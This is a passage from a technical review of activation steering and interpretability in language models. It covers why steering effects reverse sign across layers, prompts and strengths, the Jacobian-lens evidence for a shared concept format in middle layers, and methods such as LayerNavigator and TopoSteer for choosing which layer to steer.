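Later studies found similar suppression in other settings. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters on prompts where the repeated name is the wrong answer. It identified the head that most suppressed that name in each trained model, then traced the head's development through training. Suppression developed after copying, which fits one of McDougall and colleagues' suggested explanations, that such heads form to correct naive copying. *Promote, Suppress,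 Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers. In later layers, attention to answers the model had already given lowered their logits, so the model can promote an answer at one point in a list and suppress it at the next.

A model can also move away from an answer without suppressing it much. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention in the middle layers mostly builds a representation of the negated answer and only weakly suppresses the positive one. Both processes lower the positive answer's logit relative to the negated answer's. Researchers can distinguish them by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues do, and then looking at each answer's logit separately.

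### Opposite effects at different depths

Steering at a badly chosen layer can make a model do worse than it would without steering. One possible reason is that the layers that use the vector as intended come before the intervention, while those that use it the opposite way come after. If each layer $k$ changes the output by $g_k$ in response to the vector, the indirect effect of adding it after layer $l$ is

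$$\sum_{k>l} g_k$$

This is why adding the vector in the toy model had an effect of +1 after layer 1 but −1 after layer 2.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a possible example in a real model. Cacioli asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger and measured confidence as the absolute difference between the two options' logits. He trained a probe to separate numbers below 10 from larger ones, then added the probe's direction to the model's states. At full strength, this raised confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 and lowered it by 0.242 at layer 8. Random directions of the same length changed confidence by less than 0.01 on average. At layers 16, 23 and 27, the probe's direction changed confidence by at most 0.058.

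The negative value means that the model became less confident in its answer. Its average confidence was about 8, so a drop of 0.242 would rarely change that answer. The sign is also hard to predict. When the model compares 8 with 12, making 8 more like a two-digit number might bring the two numbers closer together, while doing the same to 12 might move them apart.

Cacioli concludes that the direction has opposite roles at the two depths. If the vector were the same at both layers and the effects added up, layers 6 to 8 would together have to contribute 0.621 + 0.242 = 0.863. But Cacioli trained a separate probe at each layer, so the vectors could differ in direction and length. Each probe also learned from only 17 numbers, so many other directions would have separated them equally well. Adding the same vector at both layers would better test whether its role reverses. The experiment covers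 only one model and one task.

### When the sign depends on the prompt

*Semantic Gravity Wells* shows how the choice of prompts can determine whether an average effect is positive or negative. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 questions with one word each, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The study then patched the last position's state from the normal run into the run with the instruction. A rise in the forbidden word's probability after patching means the instruction had lowered the word's support in that state, and a fall means the instruction had raised it.

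Patching the state after layer 26 raised the word's probability by 0.24 when the model had obeyed, but patching lowered it by up to 0.15, at layer 24, when the model had disobeyed. The study suggests that naming the word had made the model more likely to use it in the cases where it disobeyed.

The sample may have exaggerated this pattern. The study patched 125 failures, 25 from each of five levels of the word's normal probability. About 80% of the patched failures therefore came from the four lower levels, compared with 30% of all failures. At the highest level, the instruction lowered the word's probability from 0.94 to 0.86 even when the model disobeyed. Replacing the state after the last layer restores the normal output, so at this level it must raise the probability by 0.08. The sample's average effect at that layer was negative, so the failures at lower levels must have made it negative.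 Among all failures, the instruction made the word more likely in only 27% of cases.

The sign of a state patch's effect doesn't show what the layer itself does. For questions at the highest level, the study also measured the direct effect of each block in the last layer on the forbidden word's logit.

| Outcome | MLP block | Attention block |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| The model disobeyed | +12.4 | −0.8 |

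The two blocks in the same layer had opposing effects. Late MLP blocks lower the top token in McGrath and colleagues' model, but the late MLP block here promoted it, so the lowering is not a general rule.

A steering vector can also have opposite effects on different prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets, steering each model at one fixed layer with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they took the logit of the option that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other option, and fitted a line to this difference against steering strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

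This happens partly because a vector may also make the model favour a particular answer label. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the desired option and another 2 in favour of whichever option is labelled "A". The effect is +3 when the desired option is "A" and −1 when it is "B". If the desired option is "A" on half the questions, the average effect is +1, but the vector pushes the model away from the desired option on the other half. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind towards "A" or "B" and towards "Yes" or "No", even though they had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

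In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts. The average effect was positive for all seven, but here too steering often pushed the output for individual prompts the opposite way. Steering worked better when the activation differences between positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before they steer.

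An intervention's average effect can be positive even if it often pushes the output the wrong way. If a vector has an effect of +1 on 60% of prompts and −1 on the other 40%, its average effect is +0.2, the same as for a vector that has an effect of +0.2 on every prompt. If the proportions are reversed at the next layer, the average there is −0.2, although the vector still pushes the output the right way on 40% of prompts.

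### When the sign depends on the strength

A vector's effect can also reverse as it gets stronger. Suppose a vector of strength $\alpha$ directly adds $\alpha$ to the target's score, but a later neuron, which activates only above strength 1, subtracts $2(\alpha-1)$. The total effect is +1 at strength 1, 0 at strength 2 and −1 at strength 3.

A token's probability can fall even without an opposing component. In the earlier example of steering towards happiness, "glad" falls from 12% without steering to 5% at strength 5, because "ecstatic" has overtaken it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, the strength at which such a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. For example, if another prompt gives "table" a logit of 8 instead of 4, steering at strength 5 raises "glad" from 0.2% to 5%. The average probability of "glad" across the two prompts falls slightly,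 although happy words have become almost certain in both.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) shows that the strength of a steering vector can determine which behaviour it produces. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four lengths, including writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

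These results count against the idea that a direction always represents one concept and the distance along it represents the concept's intensity. Hewitt optimized the vectors to behave this way, but sees no reason to call the alternative, a difference between averages, natural, and notes that trained vectors often steer better. Still, the experiment proves only that vectors like this exist, not that they are common. The difference vectors that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested mostly made the target concept more frequent as steering strength increased.

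Hewitt's result also suggests that averaging over prompts at a fixed strength can be misleading. The length of the model's states varies, so the same vector can be a proportionally larger change on one prompt than on another. A vector like Hewitt's might therefore produce different behaviours on different prompts, and an average score for one behaviour could hide this.

### Finding the cause of a reversal

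1. Check the metric. Calculate the effect as a logit difference, measure how much probability has moved to other tokens, and read some of the outputs. An intervention with a strength of zero should change nothing.
2. Vary the strength in both directions. If the effect is positive at low strengths and negative at high ones, the vector may be too strong, or a later component may respond only above a threshold. If even a weak vector has a negative effect and subtracting it has a positive one, the vector works against the behaviour at that layer.
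3. Split the results by prompt. Report the share of prompts with each sign. Compare prompts by the order of the options, by whether the target word has already appeared, and by how likely the target was before the intervention.
4. Trace the reversal on the prompts where it occurs. Measure how the intervention changes each later component's direct effect. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the logit difference directly, one attention head's contribution falls by 3, and nothing else changes, so the total effect is −1. Repeat the intervention while holding that head's output at its original value. If the effect becomes +2, the head's response caused the reversal. If it stays negative, hold other components fixed as well, since several may share the response.

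## Why influence concentrates in certain layers

Many layer profiles have a band of strong positive effects with weaker effects on either side. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, for example, the best layer for steering emotions was 20 of 28, and in Llama-3.1-8B the vector for the interval between two months worked best at layers 15 to 17 of 32. Effects can fade outside the band because the model has already used the information or because later layers undo the change, but neither reason explains why the effects inside the band are large.

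An added vector $v$ affects the output both directly, by reaching the unembedding unchanged, and through the later layers' responses to it. There are four main explanations for why this effect is larger at certain layers. Later layers may share a format for concepts that $v$ matches, many layers may remain to respond to $v$, $v$ itself may make the intended tokens more likely, or a few particular components may carry the change to the output. Each explanation predicts a different profile across layers, so each can be tested for a given model and vector.

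### A shared format for concepts

Nanda (2026) explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why a common format would be useful to a model. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before it reaches the words that show which fact is needed. It therefore has to store "basketball" and "Chicago" in a form that many later components can use. If each component wrote "basketball" along its own direction, every component that uses the concept would have to respond to all those directions, so a single direction per concept is simpler.

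If the middle layers have such a format, a vector that matches it should affect several unrelated tasks. A vector for the same concept should have little effect if it is applied in layers before the format begins or points in a direction outside the format.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for this format with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which give the change in each output number per small change in each input number. For every layer $l$, they computed

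$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{l,t}$ is the state after layer $l$ at position $t$. The average covers all positions $t$, the final states at $t$ and every later position $t'$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. (For their main model, they used the state after the second-to-last layer as the final state, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

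To read a state, they multiply it by $J_l$ and treat the result as a final state:

$$\mathrm{lens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\,W_U)$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_l$ is the identity matrix. It also gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary. If we ignore the final normalization, this vector points in the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average.

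The toy model with a concept $c$ and a score $o$ shows the difference between the two lenses. After layer 1, the state $(c, o)$ is (3, 0), so the logit lens gives a score of 0. But layer 2 will add $2c$ to the score and layer 3 will subtract $c$, so each unit of $c$ adds one point to the final score. The Jacobian lens therefore gives 3 + 0 = 3, which is the model's output. After layer 2, the state is (3, 6) and each unit of $c$ will lower the score by one, so the Jacobian lens still gives 6 − 3 = 3. So the vector that raises a given output can point in different directions at different depths. Here it is (1, 1) after layer 1 and (−1, 1) after layer 2.

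In a real model, the derivative on a single prompt depends on how the model uses a concept in that prompt. If a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, pushing the state towards "spider" may raise the score of "8". Across 1,000 unrelated prompts, these prompt-specific effects mostly cancel, leaving a general tendency to say "spider".

### What the lens finds at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they numbered from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the readings were mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contained words related to the task, many of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In the final layers, the lens mainly gave the next token.

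In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones, and finally the rest of the word. Over many texts, the top reading in the middle layers often stayed the same from one position to the next, while in the final layers it changed with the token.

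The edges of the band are less certain. Sampling only some layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and in some models they are more gradual. The first third of the layers could also be unreadable because the lens fails there, since an average derivative may poorly describe the many layers between an early state and the output.

The researchers therefore ran a test that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They measured where the resulting state at that position lay on the line between the states produced by each country alone. In early layers, the state moved smoothly along the line as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country's state and then jumped to the other's.

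Something seems to change around layer 38, but it may not be the start of a shared format. Janiak and colleagues found similar jumps in much smaller models, and the jumps became sharper when there were more layers between the one they changed and the point where they measured the effect.

### Exchanging and removing concepts

To find out whether later layers use what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they took the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix $V$ and changed the state to

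$$h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which calculates how much of each vector the state contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it will contain 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. Everything outside those two directions stays the same. When the researchers made this change at every position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

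On 50 questions of this kind, exchanging the intermediate concepts produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This exchange took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked only because the vector for an intermediate concept such as "spider" contains a little of the vector for the answer, "8", both exchanges should have started to work at the same depth.

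Lens vectors are built to affect the output, so it isn't surprising that they do. The researchers therefore built other vectors for the intermediate concepts without the lens, using average states on prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split each of these vectors into a part that up to 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as intended on 90 questions.

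| What the researchers exchanged | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| Part of the new vector that matches the lens | 61% |
| Remainder of the new vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the matching part held at its original value | 6% |

This comparison is the best evidence for a shared format, because the parts represent the same concept in the same model and differ mainly in form. It also shows that most of the remainder's effect comes from later layers converting it into the format the lens reads.

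If many components use one format, a single edit should also work for different questions. The researchers replaced the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers became those for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the edit could have changed at most one answer if each type of question relied on its own copy of the country. That doesn't quite follow, because a lens vector is an average over many contexts, so it could contain a little of several separate copies and change them all at once.

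The full results were also more mixed than the example. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly present in the original state. The model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match any single token.

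The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero, but the model did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice exam questions and finding answers in a passage. It lost much less accuracy on maths problems when it could write out the steps.

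A vector in the shared format can therefore have a strong effect on one task and none on another at the same layer. When the researchers swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers found the same difference between tasks across eight passages.

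### Do later components respond more to this format?

A more direct test uses the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues passed lens vectors of length 1 through the next MLP block and compared the size of the block's output with the typical output size for random vectors. The ratio was close to 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to, the ratio stayed near 1 at every depth. The test uses each vector on its own, though, and a block may respond differently when the vector is part of a full state.

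Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a direction's influence depends on its connections as well as its depth. Two features in similar middle layers of one model both responded to the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature connected mostly to later features for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for green's hexadecimal code.

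The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to predict which in each group would change the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw texts that activated each feature and 0.381 when it also saw the feature's later connections. The connections helped, but Claude still couldn't predict most of the difference between the features.

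### How well the result holds in another model

Nanda, whom Anthropic had asked to review the work, tried to reproduce it in Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They computed the lens from 25 prompts. Tests in several languages gave similar results. When the model had to report what it was thinking of, exchanging concepts weakly shifted its answers in the intended direction. The tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed. The layers formed four or five overlapping bands, with two or three of them in the region that Gurnee and colleagues treat as one band.

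The most troubling result came from the two-hop questions, where swapping the intermediate concepts changed the answers, but swapping the answers themselves always worked better. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus one for "capital city", replacing "France" with "China" could turn Paris into Beijing without any later layer retrieving a capital. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs of this kind. Nanda also thinks the other failures may come from errors in the replication or from a weaker model.

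Nanda still finds the evidence for a common store of intermediate results convincing, mainly because of the experiments on Claude, but is less sure about its detailed structure. This seems right, because those experiments make a shared format the best explanation for why edits to intermediate concepts work in Claude's middle layers. They don't show that other models have one band of layers with the same boundaries.

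### More layers left to respond

A change made at an early layer passes through more layers, each of which can add to it. If each layer enlarged the change by 5%, it would be about 1.6 times as large after ten layers and 2.7 times as large after twenty. If this explanation is right, a vector of constant relative size should have its largest effect near the start of the model and a steadily smaller effect when applied at later layers.

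In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) report an experiment that roughly fits this pattern. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps. In a model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, they steered the text's sentiment by changing 50 sparse autoencoder features in each of three layers. The swing is the share of positive texts under the strongest steering in one direction minus the share under the strongest steering in the other.

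| Layers steered | Highest share of positive texts | Lowest share | Swing (percentage points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 76.0% | 1.8% | 74.2 | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 70.5% | 0.2% | 70.3 | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 63.3% | 1.2% | 62.1 | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 62.7% | 2.9% | 59.8 | 40–43 |

The swing fell with depth, even though a probe for sentiment was most accurate at layer 8. Almost all of the decline came from steering towards positive texts. Steering towards negative ones left hardly any positive texts at any depth, so those results could not show whether depth mattered.

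The decline is weak evidence that earlier changes have a larger effect because they have more layers to act through. The researchers chose different features at each layer, so the changes may not have been equally strong. Changes in the earlier windows also raised perplexity more, which suggests they disturbed the model more overall. Changes in the last window, which includes the final layer, still produced 81% of the first window's swing, so most of the effect didn't need many later layers.

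A diffusion model also feeds its unfinished text back into the first layer at every step, so a change in a late layer that alters one word can influence every layer in the next step. Models that write one token at a time feed their output back in too, but they can't revise a token they have already written.

The number of remaining layers can't explain where a band begins, because it would make effects strongest before the band. Billa's results in Gemma-2-2B also show that it isn't a complete explanation, since steering hardly worked at layer 13 but worked well at layer 23, which has ten fewer layers after it. Later layers may also shrink a vector instead of amplifying it. In the test on Claude, MLP blocks responded strongly to lens vectors only within the middle band, so extra layers before the band might add little to a vector's effect.

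### A direct push on the output

Vectors added at late layers may work simply because the unembedding converts them directly into higher scores for the intended tokens. Researchers could then learn little from them about how the model reaches its decision. If this explanation is right, the effect should remain when they hold the outputs of all later layers at their original values, and it should disappear when they remove the part of the vector that the unembedding converts into those tokens' scores.

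In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that choose from a list of software tools. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the model's internal state at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. To steer the model from one tool to another, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages to the state at that token. Doing this at the last layer produced the full name of the intended tool for 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools, depending on which of the eight models they used.

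The direct explanation makes an exact prediction here. No attention block follows the last layer, so the change affects only the first token of the tool's name. Four of the names began with the token "get", as in "get_weather" and "get_news". Steering from one of these to another should fail, because the model was going to write "get" anyway. This rules out 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. For a request that calls for one of the other 11 tools, steering towards any of the four names can only produce "get", after which the model always continues in the same way. At most one of the four can therefore be reached, which rules out another 11 × 3 = 33 pairs and leaves

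$$210 - 12 - 33 = 165$$

The three best models reached 161 to 163 of these 165 pairs, and no model switched between two names that began with "get".

Wu and colleagues compared the steering vector with a vector of equal length built from the unembedding weights for the tools' names. They renamed the tools so that each name started with a different token. Near the last layer, the unembedding vector changed the model's choice of tool at least as often as the steering vector did. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector changed it more often.

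They then removed the steering vector's components along the output directions of all 15 tools and restored its original length. At the middle layer where the two vectors had differed most, 92–100% of the switches remained. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs switched. The middle-layer vector therefore changed the choice of tool through its effect on later layers, while the last-layer vector worked almost entirely by raising a tool name's score.

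At the strength the researchers used, steering switched more choices at the last layer than at the middle layer. Comparing layers by success rate alone would therefore have led to choosing the last layer, where the vector did least to change how the model chose.

### Different mechanisms one layer apart

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2026) found a similar change between the last two layers. The study used reinforcement learning to train a vector at a single layer so that the model would solve more maths problems, then repeated this for every layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer (layer 27, counting from 0) closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

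The last-layer vector mainly raised the probability that the solution would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding word was "Step", but the vector helped less and was less clearly tied to a single token.

The vector for the second-to-last layer worked better, and only one block of attention and MLP followed it. The researchers tested what that block contributed by adding the vector at different points:

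- Adding it after the whole block, so that only the unembedding could use it, gave about the same result as the last-layer vector.
- Adding it after attention but before the MLP kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.
- In Qwen, also giving the vector to one attention head's values (the content that the head copies) recovered the rest. No single head did this in Llama.

The first of these tests is equivalent to holding the last block at its original output, which separates the direct effect of the change from the block's response to it. Both effects mattered, so changing the second-to-last layer altered the output directly and also through the only block after it.

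Most layers gave some gain when a vector was trained separately for each one, so the effect was less concentrated than in many steering studies. Separate training lets each vector adapt to the directions that later components use at that depth. Some of the narrower bands in other studies may therefore be the layers where a particular method of building vectors works, rather than the only layers that can influence the behaviour.

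Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. Their evidence is clearest for the last layer. They measured the average change each vector made to the final state. The change from the last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the changes from the other vectors, while the changes from layers 0 to 26 had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. Yet as an early vector's effect passed through the model, it was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for later layers. Vectors at different depths apparently start different processes that change the output in similar ways.

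### Particular routes through the model

A band may also form because a few components produce most of the effect. If so, adding a vector should work before those components but have little effect after them. As the vector is added at later layers, its effect would fall in steps at those components' layers instead of declining smoothly.

A steering vector can act through attention by changing the attention weights, which determine which positions each head reads from, or the values, which determine what it copies from them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) separated these two effects in a study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The study compared steered runs with runs in which one kind of internal quantity was kept at its unsteered level.

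Keeping the original attention weights reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average, while keeping the original values reduced it by 64%, with losses between 47% and 96% across models and sets of prompts. The steering vectors therefore acted mainly by changing what attention copied. They also acted through MLP blocks, since removing the vector itself from those blocks' input reduced the effect by about 45%. These percentages can't be added because a change in an MLP block can alter the values in later attention blocks.

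About a tenth of the connections between each model's components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Vectors built in different ways but applied at the same layer acted through largely the same connections. Cheng and colleagues steered each model at only one layer, so their results identify the connections that carry the effect but don't show that these connections cause influence to concentrate in a band of layers. Other behaviours may depend more on which tokens the model attends to.

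The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues described could produce such a step at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, because it can't respond to a vector added after that layer. Steps may be less visible in large models, where Armstrong found that reading an earlier answer is spread across more heads.

A shared format can also depend on particular attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in Claude's middle layers that most strongly and faithfully copied lens vectors between positions. They then added a concept to the states at a user's prompt and asked the model to report any injected thought. Removing those heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, removing the copying heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared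 with 2% for random heads. Many later components may therefore use the same format even if only a few heads carry it from one token to another.

### How the explanations combine

The explanations can all apply to the same profile. Suppose a model has five layers, and a vector directly adds 1 to the output score. Layer 2 writes the concept in a shared format and overwrites anything already there. Layers 3, 4 and 5 add 2, 3 and 1 to the score, respectively, when they receive a vector in that format.

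| Vector added after | Direct effect | Later layers' responses | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 2 + 3 + 1 | 7 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 | 5 |
| Layer 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 5 | 1 | None | 1 |

The band of layers with the most influence begins after layer 2, because from that point a vector added in the shared format is no longer erased. The effect then declines as fewer layers remain to respond to the vector. If layer 4's response of 3 comes from a single attention head, the drop from 5 to 2 reflects the loss of one specific pathway. The remaining effect of 1 at the end is the vector's direct effect on the output. Scaling the vector to the length of the hidden state at each layer would raise the later values and could move the peak to the end.

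Real models also have different bands of layers for different concepts in the same task. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens in Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Vectors for the three numbers would probably work at different depths even if they shared one format, because later layers use each number at a different step of the calculation.

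### Tests that separate them

The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation accounted for most of an effect. Freezing a component means holding its output at the value it had in the run without the vector.

| Test | Shared format | More layers left | Direct push | Particular route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all later layers | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
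| Remove the part of the vector aligned with the output tokens, then restore its length | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect remains | Effect disappears | Most of the effect remains |
| Add one vector of constant relative size at several depths | Works within the band but not before it | Weakens steadily with depth | Grows with depth as the state gets longer | Drops sharply after one or a few layers |
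| Change one concept in several different tasks | Each answer changes to fit its task | No clear prediction | The same tokens become more likely in every task | Only tasks that use the route change |
| Freeze a few chosen attention heads | Small loss, unless they carry the format between positions | Small loss | No loss | Large loss |

Freezing all later layers is the best first step because it measures the direct effect exactly, apart from the final normalization. If a vector raises a logit difference by 3 normally and by 0.5 with the later layers frozen, those layers account for the other 2.5. Freezing them one at a time, starting from the top, shows whether many layers each contribute a little of that 2.5 or a few contribute most of it.

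Removing the part aligned with the output is less informative in the last layers, because the Jacobian lens vectors become almost the same as the unembedding vectors. A vector in the shared format therefore also changes the output directly.

A vector built at one layer can fail at another even if later layers still use the concept, because the direction that represents the concept may change. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens vectors and the unembedding vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58. The unembedding vectors are the same at every layer, so the lens vectors must have changed direction considerably. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a vector built separately for each layer. If the new vector works where the reused one fails, the model still uses the concept there but represents it along a different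 direction.

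## Choosing the layer to steer

Researchers can rarely run all of these tests before choosing a layer to steer, so they need a method that takes less work.

### Habit, sweeps and scores

Researchers often steer near the middle of the network. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed ranking layers by probe accuracy and reported that middle layers tended to work best. The middle is a sensible first guess because the model has usually represented the concept by then, and many later layers can still use it.

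A full sweep across the layers on held-out prompts directly measures what the researcher wants to know, but the work required depends on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is the probability of "Yes", each test takes one pass through the model. If someone has to judge written responses, trying 32 layers and nine strengths on 20 prompts means generating and judging 5,760 responses. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* that such judgements also give only coarse feedback. Sweeping over combinations of layers takes even more work, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three.

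The third option is to score each layer without steering, using the states collected to build the vector. Most scores measure how well the states for the two contrasting sets of prompts separate. *Selective Steering* (2026) steers only at layers where these states separate, and *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, reports that an index of separation identifies the best layer. (Billa's linear accessibility profile can also serve as a score, but only for one-token answers.) However, separation is closely related to probe accuracy, and the experiments on steering emotions showed that the layer where a probe is most accurate can be a poor place to steer.

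### Two scores on a small example

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add a second measure to separation. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the positive and negative states for example $i$, and let $v$ be the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. LayerNavigator's score for a layer is

$$D + C, \qquad D = \frac{\text{variance between the two classes along } v}{\text{total variance along } v}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_i, v)$$

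$D$ is close to 1 when the classes are far apart compared with the spread within each class. $C$ is close to 1 when the individual differences all point the same way as their average.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks layers by how spread out the differences are. It treats each $\delta_i$ as a point and finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. Each layer's score is the total length of those lines, and the layer with the highest score ranks first.

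The table compares two hypothetical layers that have the same steering vector, using four examples and two dimensions. The positive and negative states lie on opposite sides of the origin. For instance, a difference of (3, 1) comes from the states (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5).

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (3, 1), (3, −1), (5, 1), (5, −1) | (2, 2), (2, −2), (6, 2), (6, −2) |
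| Steering vector | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| $D$ | 4/4.25 = 0.94 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| $C$ | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| LayerNavigator's score | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| TopoSteer's score | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

In both layers the class averages along $v$ are 2 and −2, so the variance between the classes is 4. The four differences form a square with sides of 2 in layer A and 4 in layer B. Three sides are enough to connect the corners, for a total length of 6 in layer A and 12 in layer B. LayerNavigator therefore ranks layer A first, while TopoSteer ranks layer B first. Both methods rescale every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 beforehand, which changes these numbers but not either ranking.

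Nguyen and colleagues prove that this reversal is general for $D$. If the class averages stay fixed and the spread around them grows, the tree gets longer and $D$ falls. The proof doesn't show that a longer tree means better steering, so the case for TopoSteer depends on its results. One might expect a longer tree to mean worse steering, since an average represents widely scattered differences less well, and Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences agreed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that if the differences form two separate clusters, the average falls between them and represents neither. They suggest checking for this by measuring what share of the tree's length comes from its longest line.

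### How much the choice matters

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on five models and six persona tasks, such as conscientiousness and self-improvement. Each task consists of yes-or-no questions where one answer fits the persona. They built the vectors and computed the scores from about 700 pairs of answers per task, then measured the average probability of the fitting answer on 100 held-out questions. They also tried a version of TopoSteer that first scales every difference to length 1. The random method picks a layer from the middle third of the network. The table shows the average percentages for steering at one layer.

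| Model | No steering | Random | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
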